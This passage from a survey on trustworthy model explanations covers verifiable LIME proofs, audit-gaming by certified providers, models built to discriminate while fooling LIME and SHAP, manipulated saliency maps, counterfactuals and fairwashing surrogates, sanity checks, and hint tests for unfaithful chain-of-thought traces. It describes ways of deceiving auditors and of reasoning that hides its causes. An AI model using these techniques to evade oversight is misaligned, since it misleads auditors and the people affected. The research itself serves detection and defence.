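This defeats the dishonest bouncer's method, because the lender can no longer invent a new harmless model for each applicant. It also can't change LIME's settings between applicants, although it could still choose settings that make its model look good before it commits.

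The proof certifies that these coefficients are what LIME produces for this model and this applicant, but not that they are faithful to the model. If the model curves sharply near her, LIME approximates it poorly, even though the bank can prove it ran LIME correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They list faithfulness, resistance to manipulation and verifiability as separate requirements, and their system provides only verifiability.

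A counterfactual would be much easier to certify than a LIME explanation. To certify that the lender would have approved an applicant with low debt, the bank has to prove one more run of the committed model, whereas a LIME explanation requires 300. The 65-year-old could also ask for a proved run on her own file with the age changed to 40. If the decision changed, she would have an incoherent pair from a single query. If it stayed the same, she would learn only about her own case at that age, but that may be all she wants to know.

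Systems for proving single runs already exist for much larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes one for a large language model called ZK-DeepSeek. The main obstacle to using these systems is their overhead. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and estimates that the overhead for frontier models is orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable.

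Research on proving explanations has advanced less. A November 2026 survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, sorts systems into proofs of a model's outputs, of its training, and of properties of its training, with no class for explanations. The closest recent work concerns training data instead of input features. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves that Shapley-style values for training examples were computed correctly. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) goes further than ExpProof because it lets an outsider check that the attributions accurately predict how the model would behave after training on different data. The outsider must retrain the model several times, but the number of retrainings does not grow with the size of the dataset.

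In a similar check for per-decision explanations, the provider would prove a measured record, such as the average sufficiency of its anchors. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, showed how an auditor can verify an untrusted owner's statistical claims with fewer model evaluations. To tell apart two rates that differ by 0.01, she has to evaluate the model on the order of 100 times instead of 10,000. But she still needs about 10,000 fresh cases from the real population, and they proved that no such protocol can avoid this in general. Fresh cases are scarce for explanations with tiny regions.

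The cases have to be ones the provider could not anticipate. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined nine published schemes for certifying properties such as accuracy and fairness, and found six at least partly vulnerable to a provider who prepares for the audit. In one demonstration, a model passed with over 99% accuracy on the audit data, then scored under 30% on new data from the same population. The cryptography worked as designed, but it certified behaviour only on data the provider could anticipate. Luck and colleagues recommend test data that is independent of the model and its training. A certified record of explanation quality would presumably need the same protection.

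Even when the data is fresh and every proof is genuine, a lender can train the committed model itself to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues say ExpProof cannot prevent this.

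## Experiments that manipulate LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that it is easy to build the kind of model that ExpProof cannot guard against. Their model decided cases purely by race or sex, yet LIME and SHAP usually attributed its decisions to something harmless.

### Models that discriminate only on real cases

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of an input, called probes. Many probes are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike the data the model receives in use. For tables of data, LIME adds random noise to each value, so a probe might describe a defendant with 2.3 previous convictions. SHAP replaces some values with typical ones from the population, which can produce a record of a 19-year-old who has worked for 30 years. Slack and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier can learn to tell probes from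 real records.

A developer can exploit this with a model that applies a discriminatory rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to inputs that look like probes. In the experiments, the harmless rule used a decoy feature. For the COMPAS and the Communities and Crime datasets, the decoy was an invented feature with no correlation to race. For German Credit, it was loan payments as a share of income.

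Slack and colleagues built their models on 90% of each dataset and explained the decisions on the other 10%. In the table, a LIME explanation counts as misleading when it ranks the decoy first, and a SHAP explanation counts as misleading when it no longer ranks race or sex first.

| Dataset | Discriminatory rule uses | LIME misled, one decoy | SHAP misled, one decoy | SHAP misled, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
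| COMPAS (6,172 defendants in Florida) | race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 American communities) | share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit (1,000 borrowers) | sex | 91% | 85% | not tried |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME originally gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the decoy feature a coefficient of 0. After the manipulation, race's coefficient was 0 and the decoy's was 0.42.

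With two decoys, the harmless rule depended on whether exactly one of them was present, so neither explained much alone. LIME ranked the decoys first and second in nearly every case, but SHAP's explanations were harder to manipulate. SHAP's values must add up to a fixed total, and Slack and colleagues think this spreads the credit over several features when no single feature accounts for the total.

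The models built to mislead LIME gave the same decision as the discriminatory rule on every held-out case. Those built to mislead SHAP matched it on only 91% of cases in COMPAS, 80% in German Credit and 75% in Communities and Crime. The Communities and Crime model, on which SHAP failed completely, therefore departed from the discriminatory rule on a quarter of real cases. It probably misclassified even more real cases as probes, because the harmless rule must sometimes agree with the discriminatory one by chance.

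The attack's success depended on how well the model's detector recognised probes. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed probes and false alarms. LIME kept ranking race first until the score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race from it completely. Models built to fool LIME did not mislead SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing either method's settings did not prevent the attack.

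After the manipulation, LIME's coefficients still summarized reasonably well how the model treated the probes, but they misrepresented how it treated defendants. A model that really relied on the decoy would have received the same coefficients, so nobody could have told the two models apart by reading them. One example is enough to prove that this can happen. But the percentages don't measure how often explanations mislead people about models that weren't built to deceive, because Slack and colleagues designed these models to discriminate and to conceal it. Ordinary models may also behave oddly on off-distribution inputs, since training does little to constrain their behavior there, but measuring that would take a different experiment.

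### Realistic probes and other defences

One remedy is to use probes that resemble real cases. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes three such methods and reports that all of them weaken the attack. Neighborhood SHAP draws its replacement values from people similar to the one in question, and EMaP alters inputs in ways that better preserve the shape of the data. CLIME restricts the probes with constraints that experts must write by hand, and works only on discrete data. Carmichael and Scheirer note that it is unclear whether Neighborhood SHAP keeps the mathematical properties that made SHAP attractive. Realistic replacement values can also lead an explainer to credit features that the model never uses but that correlate with ones it does.

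Carmichael and Scheirer's own method detects the manipulation instead. The auditor collects real cases and the model's decisions on them, then compares the decision on each probe with the decisions on the most similar real cases. If these decisions differ much more often for probes than for real cases, the model is probably using a different rule for probes. The auditor can also repair the explanation by applying the same comparison to individual probes. On real datasets, the method detected manipulated models and revealed the features that the manipulation had hidden from both LIME and SHAP. However, the method could also flag a model that nobody has manipulated, because such a model may behave unusually on unusual inputs.

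Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the product kept identifying race until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then got worse gradually. They tested it only on models built to mislead either LIME or SHAP, but not both, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. A developer who expected SHLIME could train the detector on both kinds of probe. Multiplication also fails if an attack reduces race's LIME score to zero, as it did for the COMPAS defendant, because the product is then zero however high the SHAP score is.

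The attack still works on the standard methods. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on the same datasets in ten experiments. In nine, LIME or SHAP ranked race or sex first in at most 5% of cases, and in the tenth, a decoy came first more often than race or sex. The paper's own method ranked race or sex first in over 89% of cases in every experiment, and in six it did so in every case.

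Rule of Thumb uses decisions the model has already made on real cases, so it doesn't need to probe the model. It learns to predict those decisions by adding up one contribution per feature, even when it sees only some of the features. A feature's score is how much one's prediction of the decision should change after learning that feature's value. The model's behavior away from real data can't affect the scores.

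The drawback is that these scores measure what predicts a decision, not what would change it. If a model uses only race, and postcode is correlated with race, postcode can get a score too. Rudin criticised ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS for the same reason. The scores also aren't very local, because two applicants with the same income get the same score for income, whatever else is in their files. The experiment also suited the method, since race perfectly predicts the decisions of a model that uses only race.

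An auditor who only wants to know about discrimination can use the swaps that Le Merrer and Trédan tried, changing only the race in a real record. The changed record will usually still look real, so Slack and colleagues' models would probably apply the discriminatory rule to both versions and give different decisions.

### Saliency maps that show whatever someone wants

Gradient methods don't query the model on inputs far from the one being explained, but they can also be manipulated. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that a barely visible change to an image can turn its saliency map into almost any picture. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog the saliency map of a cat. They tested six attribution methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, on 100 random images each. The network classified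 every altered image as before, with nearly the same output scores.

This experiment used an ordinary image classifier, not a model built to hide discrimination, and the manipulator controlled only the input. It is therefore evidence about models that weren't built to hide anything, but only for inputs that someone has altered on purpose.

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. Imagine all the images that get the same score as a contour line on a map. The gradient is an arrow at right angles to the contour. If the contour bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score unchanged but swings the arrow round. For smooth networks, they proved that

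change in the gradient's direction ≤ κ × d,

where d is the distance travelled along the contour and κ is its greatest curvature. With κ = 100, a step of 0.01 can turn the arrow by one radian, or about 57 degrees. Networks made of ReLU units have kinks in their contours, and at a kink the curvature has no limit.

Their defence computes the explanation from a copy of the network with smoothed ReLUs. This recovered the original saliency maps. Someone who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed method directly, but they found this much harder. The defence also needs only one gradient calculation, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

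Strictly speaking, the smoothed map explains the copy rather than the network in use. The manipulated map was the correct gradient of the real network at the altered image, so it was faithful at that one point, but it was useless for explaining another image that looked the same to people.

A developer can manipulate gradients too. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that some of a model's slopes can take any value without changing its outputs on real data. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, from the application form and from a payslip, and the two figures always agree. One model's score is the form income. Another's is ten times the payslip income minus nine times the form income. Both models give every real applicant the same score. But the gradient for form income is 1 in the first model and −9 in the second,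 which makes a higher income look like a disadvantage.

One remedy is to measure the slope only along changes that real applicants could make. Raising both income figures together by one unit raises either model's score by one. Smoothing can't help, because both models are linear.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026), a survey of attribution methods, still lists the manipulation of gradients and the attack on LIME and SHAP as limitations.

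### True counterfactuals that hide cheaper ones

A false counterfactual is easy to expose, so a manipulator has to influence which true one the applicant hears about. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, did this by exploiting the search that finds counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues' method, like several later ones, improves a candidate in small steps until no small step makes it better. The search can therefore stop at a counterfactual far from the applicant even when a much closer one exists, and a slightly different starting point can lead it to the closer one.

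Slack and colleagues trained neural networks whose counterfactual explanations can hide unequal treatment of two groups. An auditor who compares the groups finds that, on average, they need changes of about the same size to get a better decision. But when the developer adds a small fixed adjustment to the favoured group's records before searching, the software finds much smaller changes for that group. In one illustration, the adjustment changes a man's age by half a year.

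The experiment tested four methods of searching for counterfactuals on the Communities and Crime dataset, where the desirable prediction is a low risk of violent crime. It measured the average distance from the original record to the counterfactual.

| Search method | Cost for mostly Black communities | Cost for other communities | Cost for other communities after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
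| Wachter and colleagues' | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| A version that favours fewer changes | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| One guided by typical examples | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE, which returns several counterfactuals | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

With the first method, the cost for the favoured communities fell by a factor of 20. On German Credit, the cost for men, the favoured group, roughly halved. The manipulated models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones.

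Every counterfactual in this experiment could be true of the model and still deceive, because it falsely implies that the change it describes is close to the smallest that would alter the result. A verifier that can prove whether any nearer input changes the result would expose the deception, and Slack and colleagues call for explanations with guarantees of this kind.

Slack and colleagues also tested simpler defences. Adding random noise to the search's starting point cut the developer's advantage from roughly twentyfold to 1.2-fold, and the manipulated model's accuracy dropped to 75%. Letting the search change fewer of the 99 features also worked, with little effect on accuracy. A network with a quarter of the parameters was much harder to manipulate, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%, a loss that honest developers would also have to accept. The researchers assume that the developer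 knows which search method the auditor uses. They think this is realistic because regulators often publish their tests.

### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

A company can also answer complaints with a simple surrogate that supposedly summarises its model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how to find surrogates that usually agree with a model but look fairer than it is. Their surrogates were short lists of if-then rules, and they measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

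On census data, the model's predictions of high income had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The selected surrogate had a gap of 6 points and made the same prediction as the model for 91% of people. On data about reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 17 points for the model and 8 for the surrogate, and their predictions matched for 75% of people.

Explaining one decision at a time is even easier, because the surrogate only has to match the model on that case. Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated the bouncer problem on real data. They studied 2,634 women and 285 Black defendants who had received unfavourable predictions and whose cases showed signs of unfairness among similar people. They found a rule list that matched the model's prediction for every one of them. For each of the women, there was a list that showed no unfairness among the people most similar to her.

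A surrogate can agree with a model on most decisions and still understate a gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a model approves 370 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. A surrogate that approves the same people and 90 more women has a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 17, and still agrees with the model on 95.5% of applicants.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) designed surrogates around one group of complainants. The surrogates had less than half the unfairness of the original models, but still agreed with them on more than 81% of cases in COMPAS and more than 90% in three other datasets. Agreement was about as high for people outside that group, and even with other models trained to do the same task. The team concludes that agreement alone cannot reveal the manipulation.

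They suggest calculating how much unfairness varies among all the surrogates that agree closely with the model. If it varies widely, a fair-looking surrogate is poor evidence that the model is fair. An auditor who has the model's decisions and knows each person's group can skip the surrogate and calculate the gap between groups directly.

### Choosing a model for its explanation

A developer can get a convenient explanation without deceiving anyone about the model, by training many models and reporting an accurate one whose SHAP values support the desired story. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) describe this strategy in *X-Hacking*. They named it after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish one that gives a significant result.

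They tried it on 23 public datasets, using an ordinary random forest as the baseline. For 15 of them, a search aimed at both accuracy and SHAP values took less than an hour to find a model that performed at least as well as the baseline but did not rank the baseline's most important feature in its top three. For 14 of those, the search took less than six minutes. They also spent 12 hours per dataset trying to reduce the importance of each dataset's four most important features. They found no suitable model for 20 of these 92 features.

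The strategy depends on redundancy. If a lender has the same income recorded on a form and a payslip, one accurate model can use the form and another the payslip, and SHAP attributes income's contribution to whichever record the model uses. A model that doesn't use a feature loses accuracy if no other feature carries the same information.

These SHAP values may be faithful to the model the developer reports. If the bank uses a model that ignores sex, it can truthfully say so, although other features may carry much of the same information. Readers go wrong only if they conclude that any accurate model would have ignored sex. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers train many models themselves and check whether the reported value is unusual among them. Researchers could also commit to an analysis plan in advance. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has chosen a model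 for its SHAP values in practice.

The choice of model can affect an explanation even when everyone is honest. Journalists at The Markup could not query Amazon's product-ranking system, so they trained a model to imitate it and explained the imitation with SHAP. Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit with five imitations, with accuracies from 69% to 72%. "The brand is Amazon's" was the most important feature in all five, but the order of the other features differed.

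## Attribution methods tested on models whose reasons are known

It is hard to tell whether an attribution is right, because the network's actual reasons are usually unknown. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that these reasons may be shortcuts very unlike anything a person would use. Researchers therefore build or alter a model so that they know what its output depends on, then check whether the explanation identifies it.

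### Randomising the network's weights

A network with random weights is an easy test case because we know it has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the saliency maps for the same images at each stage. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change as that learning is removed.

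The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided BackProp maps did not. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, which produces crisp outlines. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using any model. They also still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on randomly shuffled labels.

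Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of their values were scrambled. The correlation with the original map therefore fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison included the signs, but stayed high when it used only absolute values.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could also determine the result. Each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so a map could reasonably highlight it whether or not the network had been trained. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both were 99% accurate. Guided BackProp highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and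 neither map looked like a random network's.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems. First, the usual similarity score favours noisy maps, because a map of random pixels won't resemble the one produced after randomisation. Gradients of ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them pass. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided BackProp did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

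Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test, and recent results are mostly reassuring. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that randomising the weights changed most attribution maps moderately or a lot, in both ResNets and newer vision transformers. But shuffling the image's pixels barely changed most of the gradient-based maps, so a method that passes one check may still fail another.

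*FedXCrop* (2026) ran the test on a crop disease classifier. Randomizing the final layer reduced each map's correlation with the original to 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell below 0.35 only when deeper layers were randomized too. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests a more favorable explanation, that the map reflected lower layers that still had their learned weights, and the test can't show which explanation is correct.

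*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied a similar check to language models and found that automated scores for how interpretable a model's internal features are can look good even when the model's weights are random. The paper leaves open the possibility that trained models' features contain something more, but these average scores don't show it.

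### Planting a shortcut

Randomisation can show that a map doesn't depend on the model, but not that it identifies the model's reasons. To test that, researchers try to build a known reason into a model and check whether the attribution method finds it. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced an early benchmark of this kind and reported that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) replied that adding a feature that predicts the label doesn't force a network to use it. If both the background and the object predict the label, the network may rely on either.

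To create a network whose reasons were known, researchers relabelled photographs of two similar species of tern by coin toss, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then added a watermark to every photograph with a positive label. A network that scores well above 50% on new photographs made this way must be using the watermark. A correct attribution should therefore assign nearly all the credit to the area where the watermark can appear, even in unmarked photographs, because the network may be responding to the watermark's absence.

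Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, using watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. They tested five attribution methods on the 70 networks that reached over 95% accuracy. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of its credit in the altered area when that area covered 40% of the image. Assigning credit at random would have put 40% there. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence, so they could easily mislead someone about the reason for a negative prediction.

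A similar test used beer reviews labelled positive or negative at random. Every "a", "an" and "the" was then changed to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Because the labels were random, the network had to be using these articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. A network's attention weights set how much each word contributes to an internal summary of the text, and many researchers had read them as explanations. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention.

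Rationale models, which have one part that selects a few words and another that makes the prediction from those words alone, did much better in the same test. Nearly all of them selected almost exactly the right words. When the researchers added similar words that were unrelated to the label, the models sometimes selected those too. The predictor is guaranteed to have seen only the selected words, but some of those words may not have affected the prediction.

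### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can remove the watermark and rerun the model. Attributions would be more valuable if they revealed shortcuts she had not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one experiment they put a hospital tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to X-rays the network had placed in other age groups, and counted the network as relying on the tag only if more than 85% of these switched to "pre-puberty".

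On tagged X-rays, the maps highlighted the tag, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag (1 means identical). But maps from an ordinary network that did not use the tag scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. When the planted shortcut was a blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even on blurred images.

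The researchers also looked at untagged X-rays, which might be the only kind an engineer unaware of the shortcut would examine, and concluded that the maps gave no clear warning of it. The maps may still have been faithful. If the network judged an untagged hand by its bones, a map that highlights the bones is correct, even though a tag would have changed the answer. An explanation of one decision covers what mattered for that input, so revealing the shortcut requires an input that triggers it.

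The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some of them knew which shortcuts to look for. Without that knowledge, no group conclusively rejected the faulty classifier, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who knew, only the group using a method called TCAV conclusively rejected it. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody has named. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argued that some methods may still detect unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on that task.

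Some newer methods look for shortcuts by comparing many explanations. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studied classifiers that use an image and a text. It measured how much each decision depended on the image, the text and their interaction, then flagged decisions with an unusual mix. A marker planted in digit images raised the image's share from 39.6% to 74.9%. At the stricter of two thresholds, the method flagged every planted image shortcut it tested and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. The looser threshold flagged 81.0% of the text shortcuts, with false alarms on 4.4% of clean inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other.

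The user doesn't have to know the shortcut in advance but does need a record of how the model usually behaves. A shortcut present in most of that record would probably look normal. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also works on whole datasets. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models.

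*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports another success, with a method that links a prediction to features of the training images. The experiment added a coloured patch to some of the dog photographs in a training set. The more common the patch was, the more the method's attributions concentrated on it.

Other recent tests have found failures similar to the older ones. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted increasingly strong shortcuts so that classifiers relied less and less on real visual concepts. The scores that one existing method gave to real concepts should have fallen too, but on a dataset of faces they rose (a correlation of −0.84 with the classifier's accuracy on clean images). *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts with known edits to test whether SHAP could identify the internal features of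 a language model that each edit affected. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions and 0.52 for removals. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that attributions detect what is present more readily than what is missing.

A planted shortcut is usually one feature in one place that predicts the label almost perfectly, whereas the reasons a network learns on its own may combine hundreds of weak signals. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests methods in fully synthetic settings, concedes that such settings may look primitive compared with real networks. Failures in these tests are therefore more informative than successes. A method that misses a watermark responsible for almost all of a network's accuracy is unlikely to be reliable on subtler reasons, but a method that finds the watermark may still miss those reasons.

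An attribution method that works in one simple setting may not work in another. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports a controlled benchmark on tabular data in which no method was best in all conditions. Zhou and colleagues' advice therefore still seems sound. They recommend training a model that must use a known feature, and checking whether the method finds it, before explaining the real model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a similar protocol for text, in which researchers plant particular words and check that the model uses them before testing any explanation.

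### When methods disagree

Most people who use attributions never run such a test and instead compare several methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared less about the exact attribution values than about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

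Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. When the methods ranked words by importance for a network trained on news articles, most pairs agreed on the word in fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions. For images, agreement depended on the size of the units being ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked large segments almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad produced rankings of individual pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

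In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of explanations for a COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0% of the pairs that included that method. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations, and could easily discard the one that reveals a fault. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to decide, and only 14% mentioned measuring fidelity to the model.

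Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong, since they measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the disagreement to how each method handles missing features and interactions. For example, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped people's ages into bands and compared the explanations before and after. SHAP's values have to add up to the output, so when the output changed, the credit for age tended to change with it. LIME's linear model has a constant term that can absorb the change, and its coefficient for age hardly tracked the output. However, LIME may have looked stable because its results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeated runs, enough to hide a real effect.

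Attribution methods can still disagree about which feature matters most. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, averaged attributions over many applicants and found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. But LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh for SHAP. The paper warns against averaging the two rankings because the result would reflect neither method.

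Explanations also vary with the choice of model, as they did in the Amazon audit. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of different models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the SHAP explanations differed on at least one of the top three features.

Agreement between attribution methods does not prove that they are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) showed that developers can train a network so that different methods agree more about it. This may make the network easier to explain, but two methods can also agree because they miss the same things.

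### Explaining a case by its region

GRANITE searches for regions of the input space where methods agree. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, look instead for regions where the model itself behaves consistently, and base each explanation on the region the case belongs to. They begin with a failure of SHAP and LIME on formulas simple enough for anyone to see the right answer. One has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

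f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

When x₆ is negative and the first four features are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and −0.6, the output is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and x₃ and x₄ don't affect it. Yet SHAP gives 0.15 to x₁ and 0.20 to x₃, so it ranks an unused feature above a used one. SHAP averages over the possible orders in which the features can be revealed. In half of these, x₃ is revealed before x₆, when there is still a 50% chance that the other formula applies. As a result, x₃ is credited with a quarter of its value and x₁ with three quarters.

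Amoukou and Brunel describe this as giving importance to features that neither influence the output nor depend statistically on features that do, but that is true only within the case's own region. By their theorem, SHAP gives exactly zero to a feature that no region uses, such as x₅. So the complaint is that SHAP mixes in parts of the model that did not produce this output, as it did with the loan applicant's job history.

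Their method, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), needs only a table of inputs and outputs:

1. For each feature, build a predictor that does without it.
2. For each case, measure how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature. This gives every case a list of numbers, one per feature.
3. Group the cases whose lists are similar, even if their inputs are not.
4. Assign a new case to the group whose members have the closest inputs.
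5. Report the group's average list as the explanation for every case in it.

In the example, when x₆ is negative, removing x₁ causes a squared error of x₁², which averages 1/3. The average is also 1/3 for x₂ and x₆, and 0 for the remaining features, which are idle. When x₆ is positive, x₃ and x₄ take the places of x₁ and x₂. The averages therefore clearly separate the two kinds of case.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on this formula and two more complicated ones. They left out the features that switch between regions and counted how many of each method's top-ranked features were truly active for the case:

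| Method | Simple formula | With curved terms | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, grouping by inputs instead | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| One global ranking for all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

SHAP's 41% on the simple formula is surprisingly low, since picking two of the five remaining features at random would score 40%. Exact SHAP values give active features three times the weight of idle ones, so active features would fill about 80% of the top two places. The team's estimation or scoring probably made SHAP look worse than it is, though 80% would still be well below R-LOCO's 97%.

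The second row of the table shows how much depends on finding the right regions. Amoukou and Brunel proved that if a group lies entirely inside one region, its attributions depend only on the formula used there. If some members come from other regions, the error grows in proportion to their share. Users who don't know the true regions can check how much the lists vary within each group. The average variance was 0.002 when R-LOCO grouped cases by their lists and 0.012 when it grouped them by their inputs. A decision tree trained to predict the groups made its first split on the sign of x₆, which gives a readable but partial account of how the whole model works.

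On two real datasets, the researchers explained boosted decision trees, then set the highest-ranked features to zero to see how much accuracy fell. R-LOCO identified important features better than every other method on the diabetes data. On California house prices, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better after that.

The method is more reliable, but it gives everyone in a group the same explanation. Its numbers measure lost accuracy, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. If the output is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, for example, both regions produce the same list of numbers, and the method can't separate them unless it also records signs. It also assumes that the effects of features roughly add up within each region, as they do in the two simpler formulas, and it did worst on the formula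 with interactions. The formulas had only two or four regions, so it is unclear whether a manageable number would be enough for a large neural network.

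## Reasoning traces tested with planted hints

Researchers compute SHAP values and saliency maps after a model has produced its output, so these explanations cannot have influenced that output. A language model that reasons in writing, by contrast, calculates each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so its reasoning trace is part of its input when it writes the answer.

The trace can therefore be a cause of the answer, which a saliency map never is, but it is not the only cause. The prompt is still part of the input, so a phrase in it can affect the answer directly. The phrase can also affect the answer indirectly, by making the model more likely to write arguments for one option in the trace. For every token, the network also does a great deal of calculation that never appears as text. So a trace can help produce an answer and still omit or misstate other causes.

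### The hint test

To measure how often this happens, researchers plant a cause themselves, much as Zhou and colleagues did with watermarks, and check whether the trace mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moves to B from something else.
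4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Researchers usually report the share of kept cases that pass the last step as the model's faithfulness rate.

The third step makes the test informative. Because the model gave a different answer without the hint, a complete account of why it chose B has to include the hint. This inference can be wrong, since answers can change by chance between runs. The test also leaves out cases where the hint only strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway.

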